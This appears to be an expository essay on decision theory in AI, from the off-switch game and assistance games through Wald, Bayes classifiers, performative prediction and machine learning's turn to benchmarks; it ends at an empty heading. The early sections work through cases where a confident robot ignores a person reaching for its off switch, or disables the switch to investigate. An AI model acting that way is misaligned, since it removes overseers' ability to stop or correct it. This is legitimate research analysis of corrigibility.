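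A robot that expects an action to help may still do better by asking first. In an example that Quanta Magazine describes, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, letting Harriet decide has an expected value of 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking.

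In general, the incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether the action goes ahead. It proves that if she always judges correctly, the robot can expect letting her decide to be at least as good for her as the other two options. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, it can expect letting her decide to be better.

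### When the person makes mistakes

If the person in the example misjudges the action at a rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero at e = 3/7. If she is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, the robot does better by switching itself off.

People often make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a different model of error, π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), in which a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent, and deferring is worth about 3.4. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

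Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the person's approval rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's choices closely match her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car's objective is clear and a toddler can't judge its driving.

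Later work allows for other kinds of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs the robot holds and any pattern of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tried several forms of limited rationality and again found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

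### A robot that has made up its mind

The robot's deference depends on its uncertainty, so it can fade as the robot learns. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and not acting 0. After watching its owner for years, the robot puts the chance that an action is bad at *p*. If the owner misjudges one case in ten, acting at once is worth 10 − 30*p* and deferring is worth 9 − 11*p*, so the robot acts without asking once *p* is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

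If the estimate is right, the robot's owner should be glad, because her mistakes would lose her more than her corrections would save. But suppose the robot has misunderstood her, the action is harmful, and she reaches for the switch. A robot that began with *p* at 5 per cent will treat this as evidence and raise the figure to about 32 per cent. Acting still has an expected value of about 0.4, so it goes ahead. If its designers left the harmful possibility out of its beliefs, it would go ahead however many times she tried to stop it.

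This is a serious weakness, because people need an off switch most when a machine is confidently wrong. Any simple model of how behaviour reflects preferences will also be wrong somewhere. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows when more actions are available. They have a partial answer for a robot that has learned its owner's utility function perfectly. It may still lack some fact about the world that she knows, so it can learn from her objection.

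They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about the action's value only through the switch. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the first example, a robot that learned the truth for itself could expect a payoff of 6, compared with 4.6 if it deferred to someone who is wrong one time in ten.

The original assistance game assumes that both players can see everything relevant. In *AI*, the transcript of a talk, Russell (2024) says that dropping this assumption creates new ways to fail. He says these don't include one that was feared, a robot tidying a room as children do, by pushing everything under the bed. Dropping the assumption could also weaken the argument for the switch. A passenger who hasn't seen the sign for a closed bridge may try to stop a taxi that is making a sensible detour. Even though she is perfectly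 rational, the taxi has a reason to ignore her. It could tell her about the sign, but she would need to be able to trust it.

### Which preferences, and whose

The off-switch game assumes that the person has a utility function and acts on it, at least roughly. Russell in effect applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of a rational agent to the machine's owner instead of the machine, and owners fit the axioms less well. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album has no utility function for the robot to infer. Benavoli and colleagues extend their analysis to options that a person can't compare, so the approach may still work in such cases, but without the single number U.

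People's preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the preferences its owner has then or the ones she will have in 2035. A machine could also gradually shape her preferences, as propaganda does, until they were easy to satisfy. He has suggested that machines should learn which ways of changing people's preferences are acceptable to them. Most actions also affect more than one person, and some of those people may wish others harm. Russell told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight.

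Russell presents these as open problems and hasn't solved them. But a designer who writes down a fixed objective has to answer the same questions, usually without noticing, and can't easily correct the answers afterwards. The objections therefore weaken the claim that such machines would be provably beneficial more than they weaken the case for preferring them to machines with a fixed objective.

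### From paperclips to Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any such game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state, where θ is part of what is hidden. A world with 1,000 states and 100 possible values of θ becomes a problem with 100,000 hidden states. This single-agent problem is far easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but the reduction assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on a joint plan beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that clearly infeasible in reality.

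In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. They also dropped the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the person again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

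In 2024, Russell described an assistant for the building game Minecraft that works out what a player is trying to make and helps as they build. He said it was doing quite well but gave no figures. Minecraft is a much better test than paperclips and staples because a player could be building a vast number of different things. But the assistant can see every block, and a misplaced one does little harm. Russell added that nobody was ready to offer such a system in place of ChatGPT.

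### Does anyone hold the standard model?

*Human Compatible* (2020), a blog review of Russell's book of the same title, questions whether anyone actually holds the standard model. The reviewer found no group of experts promoting it and few people defending it against Russell. Russell had called the neglect of uncertain objectives a huge blind spot, but the reviewer replied that uncertainty would make existing systems more complex without any clear benefit, so researchers had been right to leave it for later.

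Shah, who raised the objection about the twitching robot, agrees that researchers never deliberately chose the model. Nobody argues that we should write down a function that captures our goals with certainty. But nearly all the field's algorithms, whether they search, prove theorems or learn from rewards, need some specification of the goal before they can run. The exception he knows of is research on how robots and people interact, where the difficulty of writing down objectives is hard to avoid. On this reading, "standard model" is a fair name for how researchers usually work, and Russell's criticism doesn't depend on what they believe about human values.

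In 2022, Russell wrote that almost all current AI systems belonged to the standard model, but in his 2024 talk he said that large language models do not optimize a fixed objective. Developers train them to imitate what people write, and since people have goals, he expects the models to acquire human goals and pursue them for themselves. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it. He thinks this has made matters worse, because a machine should help people achieve their goals, not adopt those goals as its own.

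Training a language model to imitate text fits the standard model's mathematics, because it minimizes a fixed quantity, the error in predicting the next word. But that quantity scores one prediction at a time against existing text, and it gives the model no incentive to resist being switched off. Any goals that might give it one would have to come from what the model learned about the people who wrote the text.

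## Pattern recognition: decision theory without an agent

Scoring one answer at a time predates both language models and the term "artificial intelligence". In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald recast statistics as the study of decisions under uncertainty. Within a few years, engineers were using his theory to design machines that read printed characters. They took from decision theory a number for how bad each mistake is and an average over what might be true. They did not need a machine that acts on its surroundings over time.

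### Wald's experimenter

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. She doesn't know what proportion is defective, and testing every unit would cost too much, so she tests a random sample and then decides.

Wald assigned a loss to each combination of a decision and a true state of affairs, with zero loss for a correct decision. For example, the loss from accepting a bad batch might grow with the proportion of defective units. The losses express how strongly someone prefers one decision to another. Wald called them "a datum of the problem", meaning that a person has to supply them before the mathematics can start. He knew this could be difficult, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. In such cases he suggested giving every wrong decision a loss of 1 and every correct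 one 0. He thought the same shortcut was often good enough when the real losses were known but complicated.

A decision function specifies an action for every set of observations the experimenter might make. Cemmap, a research centre for econometrics, writes that it "maps potentially available data into a choice among the feasible actions". Russell and Norvig's table, which lists an action for each percept sequence, is the same kind of object.

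Wald judged a decision function by its risk, which is the expected loss plus the expected cost of making the observations. He included that cost because he let the experimenter work in stages. Suppose she wants to know whether a true average is above or below zero, and her measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. She could take nine measurements and go by their average, or she could take four, stop if their average is at least 1 away from zero, and otherwise take the other five. If the true average is 1, the second method stops early about half the time, so it uses 6.5 measurements on average instead of nine, and it makes almost no extra mistakes.

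Wald's experimenter has much in common with an agent. She decides what to look at next based on what she has already seen, and weighs information against its cost. But her choices affect only what she learns. For example, testing a sample doesn't change how many units in the batch were defective to begin with.

Both traditions also draw on the work of John von Neumann. The textbook's utility theory comes from his work with Morgenstern, and Wald showed that one can treat a statistical decision as a two-player game of the kind von Neumann had analysed. Wald paid much attention to minimax rules, which minimise the worst possible risk, because he thought experimenters usually don't know beforehand how likely each state of affairs is.

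### Machines that read characters

Printed letters smudge and scanners add noise, so the same signal can come from more than one letter. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated the choice between letters as a decision problem in Wald's sense. The designer assigns the losses in advance. The machine calculates how probable the signal would be for each letter, and a network then picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

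One of those options is to reject the character as unreadable. *Bayesian decision theory*, a chapter from a later edition of Richard Duda and Peter Hart's pattern recognition textbook, gives the rejection rule as an exercise. If the loss is 10 for misreading a character and 1 for passing it to a clerk, the machine should reject the character whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.9. At 0.9, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the loss from passing the character to a clerk.

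Bill Highleyman took the same approach. His thesis (1961) has a chapter called "The Decision Theoretic Approach to Pattern Recognition", and its two examples are reading hand-printed numbers and working out where radio signals come from. Highleyman (1962) defined the best possible categorizer as the machine whose decision function has the lowest expected loss, and credited Chow with the general solution.

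This standard problem is narrower than Wald's. The machine receives a character and gives one answer, which doesn't affect the next character it receives. Some engineers later applied Wald's sequential tests to pattern recognition, but most of the theory assumed a fixed input.

### The Bayes rule

Duda and Hart published *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* in 1973. *Duda and Hart* (2014), a blog post about the book, calls it a missing link between the decision theory of the 1950s and present-day machine learning. The central quantity is the risk of a rule *f*:

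R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct answer, and L(y, f(x)) is the loss when the rule answers f(x). E is the average over all the cases the rule will meet. (Wald's cost of observation has gone, since the input is fixed.) The rule with the lowest risk is the Bayes rule:

f*(x) = argminₐ Σᵧ P(y | x) L(y, a)

For each input, the Bayes decision rule gives the answer *a* with the lowest expected loss. Because an answer has no effect on the next input, minimizing the expected loss for each input separately also minimizes the average loss. The resulting average, called the Bayes risk, is the lowest that any rule can achieve with those inputs.

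Suppose a screening programme assigns a loss of 10 to a missed case of a disease and a loss of 1 to a false alarm. If a person has the disease with probability *p*, flagging them has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and not flagging them has an expected loss of 10*p*. To minimise expected loss, the programme therefore flags anyone for whom *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With equal losses, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

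Suppose that 1 per cent of people have the disease, and that the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. The rule flags them, although they are probably healthy. Its risk is 0.0595 per person, compared with 0.1 for never flagging anyone and 0.99 for flagging everyone.

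If the programme moves to a town where only one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has a less than 2 per cent chance of having it, and the best rule flags nobody. A machine that still used the old rule would do worse, even though its program had no errors. *Bayesian decision theory* raises the same problem for a machine that sorts salmon from sea bass and might have to work in another fish plant, and suggests Wald's minimax approach.

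Duda and Hart took what they called a "strictly Bayesian approach" in 1973. They knew that many statisticians avoided it, partly because an average loss means little when someone decides only once, and partly because there may be no reasonable way to find the prior probabilities. They thought neither difficulty was serious in pattern recognition, where a machine classifies many similar cases. Their defence of averaging relied on this repetition, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers even a single choice, because it derives the average from the agent's preferences among lotteries.

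### A classifier in the textbook's terms

The textbook's vocabulary fits the screening rule easily, and it fits Wald's experimenter even better.

| Textbook's term | Screening rule | Wald's experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Percept | Test result | Observations so far |
| Action | Flag or don't flag | Observe something else, or stop and decide |
| Performance measure | Minus the loss | Minus the loss and the cost of observing |
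| Effect of an action on later inputs | None | Determines what she sees next |

The screening rule maximizes expected performance, so it is a rational agent in an episodic environment. But it lacks three things that the taxi driver has.

The screening rule's actions don't affect its later inputs. When the taxi turns left, it sees a different street, but the rule gets the next person in the queue whether or not it flagged the last one. Lecture slides from Czech Technical University in Prague (2022) similarly contrast Markov decision processes, where the uncertainty is about what an action will lead to, with Bayesian classification, where it may be about the current state of the world.

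The rule also has no model of what its actions do. It needs P(y | x), the probability of disease given the test result, but not a prediction of whether a flagged person will see a doctor or what happens to them if they don't.

Finally, a classifier that can only flag or not flag can't gather more information. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. For someone whose first test was positive, flagging immediately has an expected loss of about 0.85. Testing again, and flagging only after a second positive result, reduces this to about 0.20, so the second test is worthwhile if the test itself adds less than 0.65 to the loss. Wald's theory covers this calculation, but the classifier can't order the second test, even if the test would add almost nothing to the loss.

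Who makes the decision is less clear. In Wald's book, a person adopts a decision function and carries it out. With a classifier, a designer chooses the function and a machine applies it to each person. The finished program may consist of a single comparison between a probability and 1/11. That threshold reflects somebody's judgement that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but the program itself does not weigh the two errors.

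Other classifiers do compare their options by expected loss. Chow's machine does this each time it reads a character, so by the textbook's classification it is a small utility-based agent. Yet it has none of the drives Omohundro describes, because its losses concern only the character it is reading, and it can only name a letter or reject the signal.

### Learning from examples

The Bayes rule requires the true probabilities, which designers rarely know. A machine could instead learn from examples, and the best-known early attempt came from psychology.

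In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) wanted to explain how a brain stores information and uses it to recognize things. His model has a "retina" of sensory points, wired largely at random to a layer of association cells. A cell fires if its input reaches a threshold, and the cells that fire push the system towards one of several responses. Each cell has a value, which determines how strongly it pushes. The first time a stimulus appears, the winning response is a matter of chance. If the active cells then gain value, the same response is more likely next time.

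Rosenblatt used probability theory to describe a network whose exact wiring nobody knows, whereas Chow used it to infer which letter produced a signal. One of Rosenblatt's probabilities is that a cell that responds to one stimulus will also respond to another. His learning rule uses activity and reinforcement, with no loss for a wrong answer. He also counted any distinguishable state of the organism as a response, including activity in a cluster of nerve cells that moves no muscle. This makes his model less like the textbook's agent than Chow's machine, which does produce an external output.

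Engineers came to treat the two approaches as parts of one subject. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprinted both Chow's paper and one of Rosenblatt's on the perceptron. The error-correcting perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake, can also be described in terms of a loss. Each correction is a small step towards lowering a loss that is zero for right answers and grows as an answer gets further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

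From the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, studied when learning of this kind can succeed. A designer who can't calculate the risk R(f) can calculate the average loss on *n* examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Empirical risk minimization means choosing the rule for which this average is lowest. It can fail badly, because a rule that memorizes the name and diagnosis of every patient in the sample has an empirical risk of zero but is useless for anyone else. The remedy is to restrict the choice of rules or collect more examples. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a designer chooses among 1,000 rules using 10,000 patients, then with at least 95 per cent probability, every rule's average loss on the sample is within about 0.023 of its true risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found conditions under which similar guarantees hold for infinitely many rules.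 The guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from the same population as the future cases.

The number of mistakes on a sample is hard to minimize directly, because a tiny change to a program's weights usually leaves the number the same and so doesn't show which way to change them. Developers therefore use smoother losses. A common one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct answer. If the program raises its probability of disease for a sick patient from 0.6 to 0.7, the number of mistakes at a 50 per cent threshold stays the same, but the logarithmic loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36. If the program had given disease a probability of only 0.001, the loss would be 6.9. That is about fourteen times the loss at 0.6, but the ratio comes from the logarithm, not from an estimate of how much more the mistake would harm the patient.

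The loss had thus become a training device, whereas Wald had used it to state a preference, though he too was willing to simplify it for convenience. A hospital can still apply its preferences after training. On average, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the program's probabilities are the true ones, so the hospital can train with it and then apply the 1/11 threshold. If it later decides that a missed case is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it changes the threshold to 1/21 and leaves the trained program alone. Because a training loss may have been chosen to simplify the arithmetic, it is not a reliable description of what a system's builders want, let alone what the system wants.

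### Planners and classifiers at SRI

At the Stanford Research Institute, the same people worked on classifiers and on planning. Nils Nilsson published *Learning Machines*, his book on pattern classification, in 1965, and presented the STRIPS planner with Fikes in 1971. In 1968, Nilsson, Hart and Bertram Raphael published the A* search algorithm, which finds the shortest path to a goal. Hart's textbook on pattern classification with Duda, who also worked at the institute, followed in 1973.

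A* scores each partial route by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. Suppose a robot has found one partial route that covers 5 metres and has at least 4 to go, and another that covers 3 metres and has at least 7 to go. Their scores are 9 and 10, so A* extends the first. If its estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects for extension has the lowest cost.

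Hart worked on both A* and the Bayes rule without having to merge them. Both minimize a number that people chose, but A* adds up costs over a series of moves, each starting where the last one ended, so it needs a map. The Bayes rule uses probabilities for one case and doesn't need a map.

His double career is limited evidence for a common theory, since Duda wrote most of the book's part on statistical classification. A robot like Shakey shows more clearly how the two subjects fit together. It had to interpret a camera image before it could store a fact such as "box 1 is at *b*" and plan what to do about the box. Recognizing the box was therefore one component of an agent. The researchers knew what the other components were for, and left them out of classification because naming an object doesn't require them.

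Some researchers deliberately kept pattern recognition apart from AI. In a survey that grew out of a 1967 talk at Harvard, Ho and Agrawala left out the AI side of the subject and showed that estimation, decision and optimization theory could account for the known classification methods and produce new ones.

### Russell's common model and Recht's history

Russell counts statistics among the fields that share the standard model, and the work of Wald, Chow and Highleyman supports him on this point. All three took losses that someone had already set and looked for the rule that minimized the expected loss.

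Pattern recognition and AI both drew on the decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s, but they used different parts of it. Pattern recognition can't have inherited its decision theory from the textbook, which appeared 22 years after Duda and Hart's, and it didn't get it from an older theory of agents either.

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells a similar story in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), a history of what he calls mathematical rationality. According to Bultheel's review of the same title (2026), Recht argues that computers entrenched this way of thinking through optimization, game theory, randomized experiments and statistical prediction. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* adds that Recht traces pattern recognition in machine learning to Highleyman's work on reading characters. Much of the book concerns medicine and public policy, so it is better evidence of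 a shared way of thinking than of what particular engineers borrowed from each other.

One of Recht's cases is the search for the cheapest adequate diet for Americans during the Great Depression. The solution cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. As with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, the objective left out something people cared about. But a bad objective does much less damage when a person decides whether to act on the answer, and this calculation only produced a shopping list, which anyone who disliked navy beans could ignore.

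Recht distinguishes people from machines more sharply than Russell does. *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026), a review, quotes him as saying, "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." This fairly describes the classifiers of the 1960s, because people chose the losses, the possible answers and how to use the result. The reviewer, a machine learning researcher who has spent most of his career minimizing average losses, thinks researchers often choose badly. He says they invent a faulty proxy, declare it the perfect objective, and forget that a rule that is best on average may be wrong for a particular person.

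Russell's criticism of fixed objectives therefore applies to pattern recognition, since a wrong loss produces a wrong rule. His worry about machines that resist correction applies less easily, because the Bayes rule doesn't depend on what happens after the classifier answers.

### When predictions change the data

A salmon stays a salmon whatever the sorting machine calls it. People and institutions respond to predictions, and a bank that predicts defaults may cause some of them. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt (2020) called this "performative prediction". They replaced the fixed population in the definition of risk with one that depends on the program in use:

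PR(θ) = E[L(z; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the program's settings, *z* is a case with its outcome, and D(θ) is the population after people respond to that program.

Suppose a bank makes one forecast of the default rate for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest when the forecast is higher. The actual default rate is 4 per cent plus half the forecast. If the bank forecasts 4 per cent, 6 per cent of the borrowers default. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 6 per cent, and 7 per cent default. The next forecasts are 7 and 7.5 per cent, and later ones approach 8 per cent, where the forecast equals the actual default rate.

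Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining leads to one if the population responds weakly enough to the predictions and the loss has a suitable shape. In the bank's case, each extra point in the forecast must add less than one point to the default rate.

A stable forecast does not always have the lowest loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and each borrower's outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the stable forecast of 8 per cent has an average loss of 0.0736. A forecast of zero is wrong, because 4 per cent of borrowers will still default, but its average loss is only 0.04. Fewer defaults make the borrowers easier to predict, and this outweighs the error in the forecast.

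In this example the false forecast is good for the borrowers, but the loss doesn't measure their welfare. If the default rate were 50 per cent plus half the forecast, the lowest loss would come from forecasting that everyone will default, because that forecast would come true and have a loss of zero. Ordinary retraining would also approach this outcome, even though no person or system was aiming for it.

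With the first set of numbers, the bank's training method determines whether the program steers the borrowers. Retraining takes each batch of data as given and ends at 8 per cent. A procedure that also accounted for the forecast's effect on the borrowers would end at zero. Both use the same loss function, so nobody could tell from the loss alone whether the program would learn to influence people. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) studied when a learner can minimize the performative risk directly, which requires learning how the population responds.

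Perdomo and colleagues assumed that the population depends only on the program now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let it depend on earlier programs too. For example, borrowers who paid high interest last year have less money this year. In this model, the population has a state that each new program changes, and the bank chooses a sequence of actions, much as it would in a Markov decision process.

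## How machine learning moved away from intelligent agents, 1986 to 2011

Engineers who built character readers left the agent out from the start. Machine learning now uses much of their mathematics, but the founders of its first journal, in the 1980s, saw the field as part of the study of whole intelligent systems. Eleven years later, the journal's founding editor complained that the field had lost touch with that goal.

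### A journal for systems that improve

*On Machine Learning* (Pat Langley, 1986), the editorial that opened the first issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, described the field as the study of how intelligent systems improve their performance over time. Langley recalled that early AI researchers had taken a strong interest in learning. When pattern recognition and AI became separate fields, learning went with pattern recognition, and AI researchers concentrated on how programs represent knowledge and solve problems. Around 1980, some of them returned to learning, partly because they hoped to avoid the years of work it took to enter an expert's knowledge by hand.

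Langley placed machine learning much closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern recognition. Like AI, it favored symbols over numbers and rules of thumb over exact procedures. Its usual problems were learning a concept from examples, learning a grammar, and learning where to look first when searching for a solution.

The first issue had four papers. Ross Quinlan surveyed programs that learn decision trees, which sort cases into categories through a series of questions. Tom Mitchell and colleagues wrote about learning from a single example by explaining it with existing knowledge. Another paper compared a program's discoveries with those of early chemists. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell wrote about Soar, an attempt at a complete cognitive architecture in which every component could learn. When Soar can't select its next step, it makes resolving that difficulty a subgoal,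 searches for an answer and stores the result as a rule, so it can act without searching next time.

Other researchers added learning to planners. Manuela Veloso and colleagues did this in PRODIGY, which used the same means-ends analysis as GPS and STRIPS. It stored the parts of a plan with the reasons for choosing them, so a robot that had taken the north door because the south door was locked would reuse that step only where the reason still applied.

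These programs had goals, knowledge and a choice of actions, so they were agents in the sense of Newell's knowledge level. They generally had no utility function and did not average over uncertain outcomes. Russell and Norvig's textbook came out nine years later, so machine learning can't have taken its first idea of an agent from it.

Langley expected some readers to worry that a specialized journal would fragment AI. He replied that nobody could study learning apart from how a system represents knowledge and acts on it, so machine learning would stay connected to the rest of AI.

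### What Langley saw in 1997

By 1997, Langley had changed his mind. In *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (Langley, 1997), an invited talk to AAAI, the main American AI conference, he said the field had become "disconnected from AI's original goal of creating complete intelligent agents". He described a complete agent as one that perceives its environment, makes plans, carries them out and communicates with other agents.

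The field had adopted more methods in the meantime. In 1986 most researchers recognized only programs that learned logical rules or decision trees, but by 1996 the journal also published work on neural networks, stored examples and probabilistic models. The range of tasks had narrowed, though, from fifteen years earlier, when researchers had done considerable work on learning for language, planning and perception. Now most were trying to make classifiers more accurate or to speed up reinforcement learning.

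Research on learning for language, vision and planning had grown, but specialists in those subjects were doing most of this work in language and vision and about half of it in planning. They too were turning language and vision problems into classification. A language researcher might train a program to pick the right sense of a word from the words around it. Vision researchers had traditionally built up a description of a scene in several steps, from edges to surfaces to objects, but most of those who applied learning now had their programs produce a single label.

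Langley included reinforcement learning in his complaint, even though it concerns agents that act over time for reward. He objected that most of it taught simple reactions in small "grid worlds", with little evidence that the methods would work anywhere more realistic. A program of that kind qualifies as an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, as does an image classifier. Langley wanted something more demanding, and his talk does not cite their book. He missed the planning and language that Newell's generation had worked on, so he was not objecting to the loss of the textbook's rational agent.

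Langley gave his three causes in a footnote. The UCI data repository, an online collection of data sets, had made experiments with supervised learning very easy. Companies wanted data mining, the search for useful patterns in their records, which rewarded work on classification. The mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods, which estimate how much an action contributes to later reward, had drawn many people to reinforcement learning. Langley was in a good position to observe all three, but he offered no figures, so they are better treated as possible causes.

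He spent much more of the talk on exceptions. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's program CHILL learned to parse sentences. It began with rules that were too general and used correct parses to learn when each rule should apply. Every good or bad use of a rule became a training example, so the learning was classification, but the learned rules controlled a process with many steps. John Grefenstette's SAMUEL compared whole strategies by testing them on simulated tasks such as evading a heat-seeking missile or crossing a minefield. Of his examples, SAMUEL is the closest to the textbook's rational agent, because it scored each strategy on its overall result.

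CHILL also shows that learning one-step decisions is compatible with building larger systems. Langley regretted that researchers had stopped building the rest of the system and now reported the classifier's accuracy as the result.

He suggested dividing AI by setting instead of by skill, so that people working on mobile robots, for example, would have to combine vision, planning and learning. He also wanted reviewers to favour work with a broader context, but doubted they would, because many were recent PhDs "trained to believe in their narrow paradigm". And he asked for new courses and textbooks that brought the parts of AI together. Russell and Norvig had published such a textbook two years earlier.

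### Mitchell's task, performance and experience

Also in 1997, Mitchell published a textbook with a definition of learning that many courses still use. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, according to a performance measure P, improves with that experience.

Russell and Norvig also use the phrase "performance measure", and in both books it means a standard for judging a program, which need not appear in the program's code. But the two definitions cover different programs, because a program learns in Mitchell's sense if it improves, and is rational if it makes the best choice available now. The vacuum cleaner with a few fixed rules is rational in its small world but never learns. A classifier whose accuracy rises from 55 to 60 per cent has learned, even if a better use of the same evidence would have given 90.

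Mitchell's definition allows any kind of task, and his examples were checkers, handwriting recognition and driving. A checkers program can get its experience by playing, so that its own moves determine the positions it learns from, while a handwriting program can get all of its experience from a file of labelled images. The definition covers both, so a learning program can be an agent but doesn't have to be.

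Researchers also came to describe the field differently. Langley's editorial had grouped machine learning with AI and cognitive science. *Machine learning*, a 2015 review in *Science* by Michael Jordan and Mitchell, places it at the intersection of computer science and statistics, though still at the core of AI.

### Why shared tests favour one-step tasks

David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, created the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1987. Its collection includes "domain theories", the background knowledge a program needs for explanation-based learning, so it was not only for classification. Langley himself had helped to create the demand for tests with a 1988 editorial urging more attention to measured performance, which ML Anthology lists as "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science".

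The US defence research agency DARPA encouraged the same habit on a larger scale. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace DARPA's turn to benchmarks to the late 1980s, when enthusiasm for expert systems had collapsed and AI funding with it. DARPA began to fund work on narrow tasks of military or commercial use, such as machine translation and finding documents. In the common-task method, as it came to be called, every team gets the same training examples, and the organizers rank the entries by a single score on separate test examples that they keep hidden.

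A hidden test set works well for a classifier because the classifier's answers don't affect which images it sees next. Anyone can run any program on the same 1,000 images and compare the scores. Suppose someone tried the same with the taxi, using a file of 1,000 recorded journeys with 20 junctions each. A new driving program that disagrees with the recorded driver at the third junction would enter a street for which the file has no images. If the program agrees with the driver at each junction with probability 0.9, it will match an entire journey with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so only about 120 of the 1,000 journeys can be used to score it from start to finish. If it agrees half the time, it will probably match none of them. The file is least useful for testing programs that drive differently from the recorded drivers, including any that drive better.

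The alternative is to let the program drive, either in a real car or in a simulator, which may not match the real world. DARPA's Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, was a benchmark that tested whole agents. But each entrant needed a vehicle, whereas a student could download a UCI data set in minutes.

Benchmarks also simplified the score. Accuracy uses Abraham Wald's shortcut of counting every wrong answer as a loss of 1. Suppose two programs each judge 1,000 mushrooms, half of them poisonous. The first program's only mistakes are calling 10 poisonous mushrooms edible, and the second's are calling 50 edible ones poisonous. The first program scores higher, at 99 per cent against 95, but the second is the better choice for anyone planning to eat the mushrooms.

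Mushrooms and irises are two of the best-known subjects in the UCI repository, but Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, could see no effect on botany or mycology from all the work on these data sets. She reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, of which 148 reported experiments. Of those 148, 55 used UCI data and 34 used only UCI or artificial data. Only one interpreted its results in the context of the subject the data came from. She also quotes a 1992 complaint by Jaime Carbonell, then the editor of *Machine Learning*, that researchers measured accuracy on the Irvine data sets "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

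Langley returned to the subject in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), written for the journal's twenty-fifth anniversary. Wagstaff cites the essay as arguing that the repository had led to too much work on classification and regression (predicting a number) at the expense of other learning problems. She also cites its criticism of "mindless comparisons" between algorithms, which show which one scored higher but reveal little about why. In 1997 Langley had mentioned the repository only in passing, as one of three causes. Now he was also objecting to how little the comparisons taught researchers about classification itself. That complaint is about poor experiments, and it would hold even if nobody wanted to build an agent.

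*Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012), a reply to Wagstaff, disputes that using standard data sets shows indifference to applications. Just before Wagstaff spoke at the conference, Yann LeCun had presented hardware for analysing video in real time, but she mentioned only the ranking of results on a set of handwritten digits that he maintains as a service to others. The objection is fair, because her counts show which data researchers used, and researchers can test a method on data about irises even if they intend it for hospitals. Her counts also show that 93 of the 148 papers used no UCI data.

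### What the field gained

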